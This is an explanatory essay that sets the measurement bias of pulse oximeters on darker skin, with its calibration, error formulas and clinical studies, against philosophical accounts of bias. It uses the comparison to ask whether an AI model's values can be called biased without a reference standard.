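# Biased instruments and biased AI values: where the analogy breaks down

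## What makes a measuring instrument biased, and why compare an AI's values to one?

In measurement, bias is error that is consistently in one direction. A kitchen scale that adds ten grams to everything has a bias of ten grams, which anyone can detect by weighing an object of known mass. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) apply the word to values, which scales don't have. They say that an AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, ranks outcomes or weighs considerations against each other in a way that favours somebody's outlook. They often add that this outlook belongs to the people who built the model, and that a measuring device takes on its makers' assumptions in much the same way.

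The pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries, is a good device for testing that comparison. Researchers have checked its readings against arterial blood tens of thousands of times, and the claim that it works less safely for patients with dark skin is based on those checks.

### From light to a percentage

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, changes colour as it takes up oxygen. A doctor wants to know the arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2), the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. A pulse oximeter estimates that share, and the estimate is written SpO2. For most people a normal reading is between 95% and 100%, according to BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones*, and a reading below 90 to 92% generally calls for medical attention.

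Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, describe the principle. The device sends light of two wavelengths, 660 nanometres (red) and 940 nanometres (infrared), through the tissue. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more of the red light than haemoglobin with oxygen does, and in the infrared the order reverses. Each heartbeat also pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light that gets through dips with the pulse. Skin, bone and venous blood absorb a nearly constant amount from one moment to the next. The device can therefore separate the arterial part of the signal from the rest, and it computes a ratio:

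R = (pulsating red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsating infrared ÷ steady infrared)

A low R goes with a high saturation. The device converts R into a percentage using a stored curve. To make this curve, the manufacturer had volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, drew their arterial blood as they did so, and recorded which R went with which saturation. This is calibration, which means establishing how an instrument's readings relate to reference values so that people can correct the readings.

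To measure SaO2, a clinician takes a blood sample from an artery and puts it through a co-oximeter, a unit of the hospital's blood gas machine that measures the haemoglobin directly rather than through the skin. Researchers treat the result as the gold standard, although a co-oximeter is a measuring device too.

Melanin, the main pigment of skin, absorbs light, but the extra absorption cannot fully explain why readings are higher on dark skin, since a steady loss of light should cancel out of the ratio. The review *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* reports a simulation by Bierman and colleagues in which the strength of the bias depended on the spectral width of the light source. A light-emitting diode gives off a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood under dark skin probably has a slightly different average wavelength from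 the light the stored curve applies to. The US Food and Drug Administration's page *Pulse Oximeters* also lists poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish as factors that can affect the reading.

### Error, bias and trueness

In metrology, the science of measurement, the error of a reading is the difference between the reading and the reference value it is compared with. Part of the error is random and scatters when the measurement is repeated, so averaging many readings reduces it. Averaging does not reduce the systematic part, which stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements.

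The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines bias as an "estimate of a systematic measurement error". It is an estimate because people can't observe systematic error directly. They infer it from a limited number of comparisons, and the inference can be wrong. The JCGM defines a related term, *measurement trueness*, as how closely the average of an infinite number of repeated measurements would agree with a reference value. Trueness concerns only systematic error, so a device can have good trueness even if its readings scatter widely. Both terms require a reference value. Without one, we can still describe the spread of the readings, but not their bias or trueness.

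For oximeters, researchers use two formulas. With n pairs of readings,

bias = (1/n) × Σ (SpO2 − SaO2)

ARMS = √[ (1/n) × Σ (SpO2 − SaO2)² ]

Bias is the mean error, so a positive bias means that the device overestimates blood oxygen on average. ARMS (accuracy root mean square) measures the typical size of the errors regardless of direction, because squaring removes their sign. The square of ARMS equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, so ARMS combines systematic and random error.

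An invented example illustrates both. Six patients, in two groups of three, each have an oximeter reading and an arterial blood sample taken at the same moment.

| Invented data | SaO2 (%) | SpO2 (%) | Errors | Bias | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 88, 90, 92 | 88, 91, 92 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Group B | 86, 88, 90 | 90, 91, 93 | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | 3.37 |

The errors in group B add up to 10, so the mean error for its three patients is 3.33. The squared errors are 16, 9 and 9, with a mean of 11.33, so the root-mean-square error is 3.37, compared with 0.58 in group A. The errors vary around their own mean by the same amount in both groups (a variance of 0.22), so the whole difference comes from bias. Group B's patients are sicker, with a true saturation averaging 88% against 90% in group A, but their readings average 91.3% against 90.3%. A nurse relying on the readings would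 therefore attend to group A first, when group B should come first.

Without the SaO2 column, the table shows only the device's readings, which are 88, 91 and 92 for group A and 90, 91 and 93 for group B. If the true values in group B were 90, 91 and 93, the device made no error there, and the group's patients were slightly healthier than those in group A. If the true values were 86, 88 and 90, as in the table, the device was badly off, reading three or four points too high. If they were 93, 94 and 96, it read three points too low. Even a million more readings from the same device would not show which case is true, because each would be equally compatible with a faulty device and with healthier patients. Equal readings would not rule out bias either, since two groups that both averaged 91% could still have true averages that were far apart.

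### What the comparisons with arterial blood found

In the best-known comparison, from 2020, American researchers used hospital records to pair oximeter readings with arterial measurements taken no more than ten minutes apart. They collected about 48,000 pairs from the University of Michigan Hospital and from intensive care units at 178 hospitals. They then counted how often the arterial value was below 88% when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, a range that looks tolerable. At Michigan, this happened for 11.7% of these readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In the intensive care units, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

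Those numbers are strong evidence that something was wrong, but they have weaknesses. The records gave the patients' race, not their skin tone. A sick patient's oxygen level can also change in ten minutes. And a count that starts from the device's reading depends partly on how ill each group was. If one group has more patients with very low saturation, more of its patients at any given reading will have very low saturation, even if the device errs identically for everyone.

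Earlier clinical studies had disagreed. The systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* covers 18 prospective clinical studies that all used arterial blood as the reference, and nine of them reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine enrolled 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand but had only one participant in its dark-skin group. It could compare light skin only with medium, so its null result is weak evidence about accuracy on dark skin.

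Researchers on the EquiOx study at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital took simultaneous oximeter readings and blood samples from 631 intensive care patients between 2022 and 2024, for a total of 1,760 observations. They measured skin pigment with a spectrophotometer, which records how much light the skin reflects. Carolyn Hendrickson presented the results at a conference in March 2025. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports a median bias of −1.7 percentage points, and the median was negative in every pigment group. The oximeters mostly read too low, but by about half a point less in dark skin after adjustment. MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* gives adjusted mean biases of −2.4 for White patients, −1.5 for Black patients, −1.4 for Asian patients and −1.9 for Hispanic patients.

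On average, then, the device's readings were closest to the true values for patients who were not White, but this does not mean it served them best. A reading that is too low may lead to unnecessary oxygen, while one that is too high can leave a dangerous shortage unnoticed. One observation in five had a positive bias, and those observations were more likely in patients with dark skin, diabetes, poor circulation, or low oxygen to begin with. The two findings are compatible because, if errors scatter widely around −1.7, a small upward shift brings the average closer to zero and also pushes more individual errors above zero.

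Hendrickson also pointed out that oximeter readings are much more uncertain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers who take part in validation studies, a point the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* quotes. Volunteers of any skin colour differ in this way from the patients who most need the reading. The overall ARMS in EquiOx was 3.9%, worse than current regulatory guidance allows.

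The most detailed evidence so far is a January 2026 paper by Martin and colleagues. They tested five fingertip oximeter models that the National Health Service in England had given covid patients to use at home. In 24 intensive care units, they collected 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 patients, deliberately over-recruiting patients with darker skin, and they too measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer. Their main analysis compared device readings at the same arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2), which avoids the problem with counts that start from the reading. For the same SaO2, the five models read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

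Even a point or so can matter, because the health service had told patients at home to seek help when the reading fell to 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues worked out how often a device would read above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or less. From the best model to the worst, the rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with dark skin. False alarms were rarer in dark skin. All five models also read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so readings for darker-skinned patients were more accurate than those for lighter-skinned patients when oxygen was plentiful, but less accurate when it was low. Martin and colleagues write that their findings undermine the "simplistic view" that oximeters work worse in dark skin. Their patients were on ventilators and may have had poor blood flow in the fingers, so the exact figures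 may not apply to people at home.

Not all devices share the fault. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), a preprint, reports a laboratory test of 34 oximeters on healthy adults whose oxygen saturation the researchers lowered step by step to 70%. Eleven of the 34 had a more positive bias in dark skin than in light skin. The researchers then applied several sets of rules to the same measurements. Twenty-eight devices passed the 2017 standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which accepts an ARMS of up to 4%, and 22 passed the FDA's 2013 guidance, which sets the limit at 3%. Both bodies are now adding limits on how much a device's performance may differ between skin tones. Twenty-one devices met the criteria the researchers expected from ISO, and one met those they expected from the FDA. Eighteen could pass or fail depending on which participants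 the analysis included.

In the United States, the FDA's 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters still applies. Its planned replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), has been a draft since January of that year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2 October 2026) lists finishing it among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming fiscal year. The draft would have manufacturers test on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, whereas the current ISO standard calls for ten people and has no skin tone requirement. Martin and colleagues doubt that even the draft goes far enough, because it would allow a 1.5-point difference in bias across a wide range of skin tones. That is about the largest difference they found, and it was associated with many missed cases.

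Some of the disagreement in these studies is about how large the bias is, in which devices, and at what saturation. These are factual questions that can be settled with more arterial samples, and five years of sampling has led to considerable correction of the first impression. The rest of the disagreement is about how much error to accept and whether missing a shortage of oxygen is worse than raising a false alarm. Blood samples are relevant to that decision but can't settle it. Still, the people who argue over 1.5 points at least agree on what the points measure.

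### An AI model's values, and the case for the analogy

A model's values are the stable pattern in how it ranks outcomes and weighs considerations, as shown by its judgements and choices. For example, a user might ask a chatbot, in many different wordings, whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth when the family begs her not to. If the model nearly always says she should, and also favours candour over comfort in similar cases, that pattern is part of its values. This definition does not require the model to feel or want anything.

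These patterns have several origins. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text full of praise, blame and advice. Developers then pay people to compare the model's answers, and adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. They also write a document describing how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and train the model to follow it. People choose the text, the raters and what the document says, and the same methods with different choices would have produced a model with somewhat different values.

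In Stanford University's *Debiasing artificial intelligence*, James Zou, who works on biomedical data science, and Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science, draw a lesson for AI from the oximeter. Zou calls it "an instructive example" of what happens when developers collect data from too narrow a range of people. Schiebinger says that "the white body and the male body have long been the norm in medicine". They fear that medical AI will repeat the mistake, and they have some evidence that its developers are not checking for it. Zou and colleagues reviewed 130 medical AI devices that the FDA had approved and found that developers had evaluated 126 of them only on data collected earlier, and that fewer than 13% of the public summaries reported sex, gender or race.

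The argument for comparing an AI's values to a biased instrument is that both can be biased without anyone intending it. An oximeter can be wrong for some patients even if its makers have no opinion about them, because they calibrated and tested it on one kind of person. Its readings look equally precise for everyone, so a user with a single patient can't notice the error. An AI developer can make the same mistake at more stages. If the raters come from a few countries and professions, and the people who wrote the specification went to similar universities, the model will give answers that seem sensible to people like them. It will answer everyone else in the same calm, fluent tone. Sincerity doesn't prevent the bias in either case, and people who share the developers' outlook will struggle to detect it. For both products, the remedy seems to be drawing on a wider range of people and testing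 on those the makers left out.

It is a good argument about causes, but Zou and Schiebinger apply it only to devices that are right or wrong about a patient. If a program that looks for tumours in scans does worse for women, a biopsy can show it, just as an arterial sample can show an oximeter's error. That kind of check is missing for values. Imagine that one model recommends telling the dying patient the truth in 80% of cases and another in 40%. Those figures are like the SpO2 readings in the invented example once the SaO2 column is removed. Either model may be off, or both, and we can't tell which from the gap between them. Hospital staff can restore the SaO2 column by drawing blood, but a critic who calls one of the models biased has to say what the equivalent measurement would be for values.

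## Does every charge of bias need a standard?

The critic might reply that the word "bias" doesn't always call for a measurement, since people call coins, referees and newspapers biased without taking one. Philosophers have two main accounts of what these things have in common, which disagree about whether a bias is a fault by definition. But on both accounts, anyone who complains about a bias has to rely on some standard.

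The word "bias" comes from the English game of bowls. In a book excerpt printed by the Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly explains that makers weighted one side of each ball, usually with lead, so that it rolled in a curve. The bias gave the game much of its interest, so it was not a defect. But a player could describe the curve only by comparing it with the straight path of an evenly weighted ball.

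### Departures from a standard

Statisticians define the bias of a method of estimation as

bias = E[estimate] − true value

where E stands for the expected value, the average that the method would give over endless repetitions. The formula for an oximeter's bias is a practical version of this, with a limited number of readings and with arterial samples in place of the true value.

A statistical bias can be worth having. Suppose the true value of something is 10, and an unbiased method gives estimates that scatter around 10 with a variance of 25. If we multiply every estimate by 0.8, they centre on 8, a bias of −2, but their variance falls to 16. The mean squared error, which is again the squared bias plus the variance, drops from 25 to 20, so by that measure the biased method is more accurate. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, point out that designers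 often choose biased methods deliberately for this reason, especially when they have little data.

The philosophers Danks and London therefore use "bias" neutrally, for any deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, legal or moral, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the American figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the general population. Whether either deviation is also a moral bias depends on what a just distribution of jobs would be, and on why people entered these professions or stayed out of them.

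The standards can also conflict. Developers of a program that will help allocate healthcare may not want it to reproduce today's unequal treatment, so they might deliberately train it on data that misrepresent the present population. This would make the program statistically biased so that it will be morally unbiased. The law may also forbid a program to use information that helps it predict, in which case the program can meet the legal standard only by departing from the statistical one.

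Danks and London conclude that claims of bias "require concrete specifications of the relevant standard(s) or norm(s)". Researchers often omit these specifications. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) write that "biased" always implies an unstated "relative to", and they cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of the term. Murray-Rust and colleagues think the omission does most harm with language models in general use. A law or a benchmark can supply the standard for a program that decides on loans, but they see nothing that supplies one for open-ended conversation.

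A critic who calls a chatbot biased needs to name a standard that the chatbot ought to meet, because everything departs from some standard. The members of a chess club are not a random sample of their town, and a vegetarian cookbook departs from the average diet. If the critic could pick any standard, the charge of bias would always be true and would never matter.

### Kelly's norm-theoretic account

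Kelly makes that requirement central in *Bias* (2022). On his norm-theoretic account, objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. These norms include moral norms, such as treating people with respect, and norms of belief, such as following the evidence.

The departure has to be systematic because random mistakes don't consistently favor one direction. A basketball referee who guesses at every collision will often misapply the rules, but his mistakes will hurt both teams about equally, so we would call him incompetent rather than biased. We would call him biased if he gave every doubtful call to the home team.

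The norm has to be genuine, and a norm isn't genuine just because people follow it. In a town where shopkeepers customarily serve one minority last, a newcomer who serves customers in the order they arrive consistently departs from the custom in the same direction. On Kelly's account, the other shopkeepers would be wrong to call her biased, because no genuine norm requires her to do what they do.

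A charge of bias combines a claim about behaviour, which observation can establish, with a claim about which norms have real authority. Two people can therefore agree on everything a referee or chatbot does and still disagree about whether it is biased. This helps explain why each side in a dispute so often sees bias in the other.

Kelly holds that samples, procedures and algorithms can be biased as well as people, and he denies that any of these is the basic case from which the others derive. An AI model could therefore be biased even if it has no beliefs or intentions. He also holds that a biased procedure can produce an unbiased result, so evidence that developers made a model in a biased way would not be enough to show that its values are biased.

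Many familiar biases violate the symmetry norm, which requires us to treat relevantly similar cases alike. An admissions office violates it by rejecting women whose qualifications match those of the men it accepts. Rejecting people with worse qualifications is consistent with the norm, because that difference is relevant. People can disagree about which differences are relevant. Some think a college may favour the children of its former students, while others think parentage should count for nothing.

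Someone can also respect symmetry and still behave badly. Forrest Gregg, who played American football for the coach Vince Lombardi, said that Lombardi treated all his players the same, like dogs. If that is true, Lombardi was harsh without being biased.

Kelly also denies that symmetry is always a genuine norm. His example is Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The donkey ought to pick a bale, which means treating like cases differently. If it always picked the one on the left, we might say it had a bias to the left, but we would not criticize it for that.

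### Mistakes that nobody calls bias

Some systematic departures from a standard don't seem to be biases. In *Varieties of Bias* (2024), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives the example of someone who always pronounces the logician Gödel's name as "girdle". He is consistently wrong, but we wouldn't call him biased.

Errors of logic raise the same difficulty. Suppose a woman knows that rain makes the street wet, sees that the street is wet, and concludes that it must have rained. She has forgotten that a street cleaner could have wetted it. If she makes this kind of mistake on every subject, whatever the conclusion, she is bad at logic. We would suspect bias only if she tended to make it when the conclusion suited her.

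A harder case is another basketball referee, who blames the attacker for every collision with a defender, whichever team is attacking. Under the rules, the attacker commits the foul if the defender was already in position, and the defender commits it if he slid sideways into the attacker's path. The referee departs from the rules systematically, so he is biased by Kelly's definition, although he favours neither team. A supporter of Kelly could say that the referee is biased towards defenders. But both teams attack and defend, and a losing coach who accused him of bias would be making the wrong complaint.

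The referee is like the kitchen scale that adds ten grams to everything. The scale is wrong in the same way for everyone, which is enough to count as bias in metrology. In everyday speech, people tend to reserve the word for errors that favour one side. The public charge against oximeters uses both meanings. The oximeters in the EquiOx study mostly read too low, whatever the patient's skin pigment. If they had read low by the same amount for every patient, an engineer would still have called them biased, but nobody would have called them racially biased.

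Kelly discusses mispronunciation and bad long division himself. He replies that his account is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, a cleaned-up version of a messy concept that captures what is theoretically important about it and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. He also observes that typical cases of bias violate symmetry by favouring one person or conclusion over another. The man who says "girdle" isn't doing this, which may be why "bias" sounds wrong for his mistake.

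This reply handles mispronunciation well enough. It is less convincing for the bad logician and the referee, because mistakes in reasoning and judgement are not marginal to the subject of bias. Kelly could require every bias to violate symmetry. That would exclude all these cases, but it would also exclude the kitchen scale, and he would have to rely on a norm that he thinks we should sometimes break.

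His account also faces cases of the opposite kind, where something is biased but nobody has done anything wrong. A bent coin may land heads 60% of the time without breaking any norm. Kelly handles such cases by distinguishing a pejorative sense of "bias", which expresses criticism, from a non-pejorative one. The coin departs from the standard set by a fair coin, but we don't criticise it for that.

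Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that distinguishing pejorative from non-pejorative senses of "bias" fails to save Kelly's account from its counterexamples, and he suspects that the word has no non-pejorative sense. Kelly can't easily say that the bad logician is biased only in the non-pejorative sense, because we do criticise people for invalid arguments.

In his reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly resists the idea that everyone who uses the word "bias" without criticising anything is misusing it. The statistical definition supports him, since it gives the neutral use an exact meaning. But a technical definition may be a poor guide to ordinary English, and Berker's suspicion fits public arguments about AI rather well. Someone who writes in a newspaper that a chatbot has biased values almost certainly means it as a criticism. If she did mean it neutrally, she would not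 yet have objected to the chatbot.

### The functional account

Johnson and Louise Antony, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts, base their functional account on the neutral sense of "bias" that Berker rejects. They hold that a bias is whatever systematically settles a question the evidence leaves open, whether the effect is good or bad.

Evidence always leaves more than one possibility open. Take the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all of them, and so does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2). When x is 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9, and the three points can't show which is right. A program that picks the line does so because it has a built-in preference for simple formulas. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias. In 1980, the machine learning researcher Tom Mitchell argued that a learning program without one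 could not generalise to new cases.

Human vision works in a similar way. The visual system assumes that light comes from above, so people looking at a flat drawing of a shaded circle see a bump or a hollow, depending on where the shading lies. That assumption is usually right under the sun. Johnson imagines deep-sea creatures whose light comes from cracks in the sea floor. Their visual systems would probably make the opposite assumption, and they would see hollows where we see bumps.

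Johnson extends the account to prejudice with a story about Mary, whom three evaluators reject for graduate study in mathematics. One has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Another sincerely believes in equality but thinks Mary just seems unsuitable. The third is a program that learned from the records of successful students, most of them men. The evaluators work differently inside, but each moves from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. On the functional account they share a bias, even though only one holds an openly sexist belief.

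The definition doesn't explain what is wrong with rejecting Mary, since the assumption about light fits it equally well. Johnson accepts that the account needs a further theory to tell good biases from bad ones. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, offers one. Stage magicians use bent coins to delight an audience, and cheats use them to take money from people who think the coin is fair. The coin has the same bias in both cases, and the difference is where someone uses it.

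Antony argues that human biases work the same way. People readily agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. The habit of generalising from a few dangerous cases is often efficient and usually harmless, but when people apply it to an unfamiliar religion or ethnic group, it produces prejudice. The good and bad results come from the same habit, so we can't tell them apart by their origin. Antony places the fault in the environment where the habit operates.

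Antony needs norms to call an environment bad, and she names two. Objectivity requires inquirers to have no stake in the answer, which is why tobacco companies should not fund research on smoking. Justice determines when people may favour those they love. Antony thinks parents do nothing wrong by putting their own children first in a society where every child has good schools and healthcare, but that the same favouritism is unjustifiable where other children lack these things. A critic who rejects impartiality as an ideal may struggle to defend norms like these, a problem Antony calls the bias paradox.

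Kelly objects that many typical biases don't involve open questions. A judge who acquits an old friend despite conclusive evidence would be an example, since the evidence has already settled the question. Johnson sees more agreement between the two accounts than Kelly does. The donkey's evidence doesn't favour either bale, so a habit of going left both violates symmetry and settles an open question.

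If we extend the functional account to values, nearly everyone is biased. A doctor may know everything about a dying patient's condition and still not know whether candour matters more than the family's wishes. Whatever consistently settles that question, in a doctor or a chatbot, is a bias in the functional sense. No developer could then build a model with unbiased values, and a critic who found a bias would still have to show that it was a bad one.

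### Applying a standard and choosing one

A bad bias may lie in how someone applies a standard or in how they chose it. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in 1993, and Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how Franke later developed it for automated decisions. A bank that asks only one group of loan applicants for payslips is biased in applying its standard. If it asks everyone for payslips because its managers expect the rule to keep that group out, it is biased in choosing the standard. Franke also calls bias "discrimination" if it aims to exclude people and "arbitrariness" if it doesn't.

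| | Discrimination | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a standard unevenly | A banker asks only one group for payslips | An oximeter reads higher on dark skin at the same saturation |
| Choosing a standard in a biased way | A banker asks everyone for payslips in order to exclude one group | A banker asks everyone for payslips because the bank always has |

Statistics that reveal uneven application can miss a biased choice. In the 1970s, graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a much smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants overall, yet each department accepted roughly the same share of both. In an invented example, one department accepts 60% of both men and women, and another accepts 20% of both. Eighty men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the second. The university then admits 52 of the 100 men and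 28 of the 100 women, although neither department favours either sex.

Nozick asked why the departments that women applied to had so few places. He suggested that the university might have given those departments less money because so many of their students were women. He said the admission figures couldn't rule this out, but he didn't claim it had happened. To find out, someone would have to investigate how the university set its budgets.

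People who call a model's values biased are usually objecting to the choice of standard. Suppose a chatbot puts candour above comfort for every user who asks about a dying relative. A critic who thinks that families deserve more say will object even though the chatbot applies its standard evenly. If it were candid only with men and comforted women instead, she could object to the uneven treatment without deciding how much candour is right.

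Franke describes someone who learned ethics from a textbook and applies Immanuel Kant's principles evenly to every case, but never read the chapters on other theories. His choice of standard is arbitrary, and reading the rest of the book would make it less so. AI developers who all had a similar education could be in the same position. But evidence that they considered too few options doesn't show that they chose badly. The Kantian might finish the textbook and remain a Kantian, with good reason. To show that he was wrong, a critic would need a standard for choosing between standards, and people disagree about which one to use.

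An oximeter can't be biased in this way, because its makers and its critics both want it to estimate arterial oxygen saturation. The device doesn't choose what it measures, and an AI model doesn't choose its values in any ordinary sense either. But the people who selected the model's training text and wrote its specification built in a way of ranking outcomes, and critics dispute that ranking.

The closest complaint about an oximeter would be that doctors should measure something else. A patient with severe anaemia can have a saturation of 98% and still be short of oxygen, because her blood contains too little haemoglobin. A doctor who relied only on the oximeter would miss the danger, but nobody would call the device biased for giving the correct saturation.

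## Is there anything for a set of values to be wrong about?

An oximeter's reading can be wrong because it is about the oxygen in a patient's blood. It is less clear what a preference for candour over comfort is about. In 1957, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a shopping list.

### The shopper and the detective

A man shops with a list of things to buy, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he puts in his basket. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that the detective should then correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket.

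Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to statements and desires to commands. A command such as "Shut the door" may be rude or unwise, but it can't be false.

An oximeter's reading is like the detective's list. If it shows 97% and the arterial sample shows 88%, the reading is wrong and should be corrected to match the blood. A model's priorities look more like the shopper's list. Suppose a chatbot favours telling dying patients the truth, and a user tells it that doctors at her hospital usually hide bad news. The chatbot should now answer differently if she asks what those doctors do, but it need not change its answer about what they ought to do.

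If priorities don't report anything, they can't have instrument bias, because they have no reference value.

The distinction is hard to state exactly, however. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed a test: a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to remain and move the person to act. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, offer counterexamples. A driver who sees a puddle shimmering on a hot road knows it is an illusion and still believes the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but stops wanting it as soon as they start losing. Smith could say that a belief disappears when the person comes to believe the opposite, but then he would be using belief to explain what belief is. These examples challenge Smith's definition more than the distinction itself, since we can still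 tell that the driver has a belief and the fan has a desire. But they do mean that there is no agreed test for telling beliefs from desires in a chatbot.

Anscombe's example also suggests that direction of fit can depend on use. The shopper's list and the detective's might match word for word, and nothing on the paper would show which was which. An oximeter has no beliefs, but its number is a report because the manufacturer calibrated it against blood and doctors read it as one. Likewise, a hospital could consult a model's ranking as a report on what is right, or let the same ranking guide what the model writes to patients. But using something as a report, as people have done with tea leaves to predict the future, doesn't guarantee that there is anything for it to report.

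### Desires as appearances of the good

The philosophers Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie think desires resemble instrument readings. They hold that to want something is for it to appear good to you, much as a stick in water appears bent. This appearance differs from a belief, because you can believe a visit to the dentist would be good without it seeming good to you at all.

Sergio Tenenbaum defends a similar view. His *Guise of the Good* (2013) discusses a squash player, invented by Gary Watson, who loses a match and feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent, though he doesn't believe there is anything good about doing so. Tenenbaum compares the urge to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. If that is right, a desire can misrepresent value the way a faulty device misrepresents oxygen, and a person whose desires consistently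 misled him in one direction would have something very like instrument bias.

Differences between people's desires would not be enough to show this. Oddie argues that experiences of value depend on perspective, as vision does. In a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Value, Reality and Desire*, he says that the value may be the same for everyone even though people's desires persistently differ. Someone who sees the nearer of two equal-sized houses as larger isn't necessarily making a mistake, and neither is a mother who cares more about her own daughter's exam than about a stranger's. A critic who applied this to two chatbots would have to allow for perspective before calling either one biased, and it is hard to say what perspective a chatbot has.

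The view has trouble with depression, in which people may see that something is good and have no wish to pursue it. It also has trouble with animals. Rats want to get away from cats, but they don't seem to represent anything as good. Tenenbaum replies that a thing can appear good to a creature that has no concept of goodness, because the appearance may consist in the desire's role or aim. This reply would make it easier to say that things appear good to a chatbot, but it also makes the appearance less like an instrument's reading. If "it appears good to the rat" means little more than that the rat's behaviour aims at it, we lose most of the reason to think that the rat could be accurate or inaccurate.

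An appearance of goodness can be accurate only if some things really are good. People have had vivid experiences of ghosts, but the vividness isn't evidence that ghosts exist.

### What a model says and what it chooses

A chatbot also makes moral statements, such as "Doctors should not deceive dying patients." Whatever is going on inside the model, that sentence has the form of a claim, so a user can ask whether it is true. The model's choices are separate from its statements. The same chatbot might say that honesty comes first, and then leave out the prognosis when a doctor asks it to draft a letter to a patient.

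A critic should therefore say whether she objects to the statements or the choices. If she objects to the statements, direction of fit is no obstacle. If she objects to the choices, she can state the priority they reveal ("comfort matters more than candour here") and call that statement false. Similarly, "he ought to buy butter" can perhaps be false even though the shopper's list can't. The question is then whether moral claims are ever true or false, and what makes them so.

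The answer also depends on what we take the model's statement to be about. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, imagine a model that sees nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that we might read this as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society, rather than immediately treating it as a moral error. On that reading, the model's statements can be checked against what people think. They could also be a biased record of it because, as Pock and colleagues point out, cultures with strong oral traditions may leave little trace in the digital text that models learn from. But someone who asks a chatbot whether she should help her friend is not usually asking what other people think.

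### Where a moral standard could come from

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Its main positions differ widely on what a critic can measure a model's values against.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true because of facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. Naturalists are realists who think these facts are part of the world that science studies. In 1986, Peter Railton described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him, whatever he currently wants. Railton then explains moral rightness as what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally and the facts were fully known. On this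 account, a model's values would be biased if they consistently gave some people's interests too little weight. Railton's standard comes closest to arterial oxygen, since what is good for Lonnie depends on facts about him that a critic can get wrong. The requirement to count everyone equally is more open to dispute, and Railton accepts that a person could fail to meet it without being irrational.

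Richard Boyd, another naturalist, compares goodness to health, which is a cluster of conditions that tend to support each other, such as a sound heart and restful sleep. Boyd thinks goodness is a similar cluster, which includes friendship, autonomy and the satisfaction of other human needs. He thinks the word "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster has shaped how people use the word. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object with a story about a distant planet where a different cluster has shaped the use of "good". Boyd's theory implies that we and the planet's inhabitants would be talking about different things, but it seems more natural to say that we would disagree about what is good. If Boyd is right about reference, a critic and a developer from sufficiently different moral traditions might also be talking about different things when they seem to disagree about what is good.

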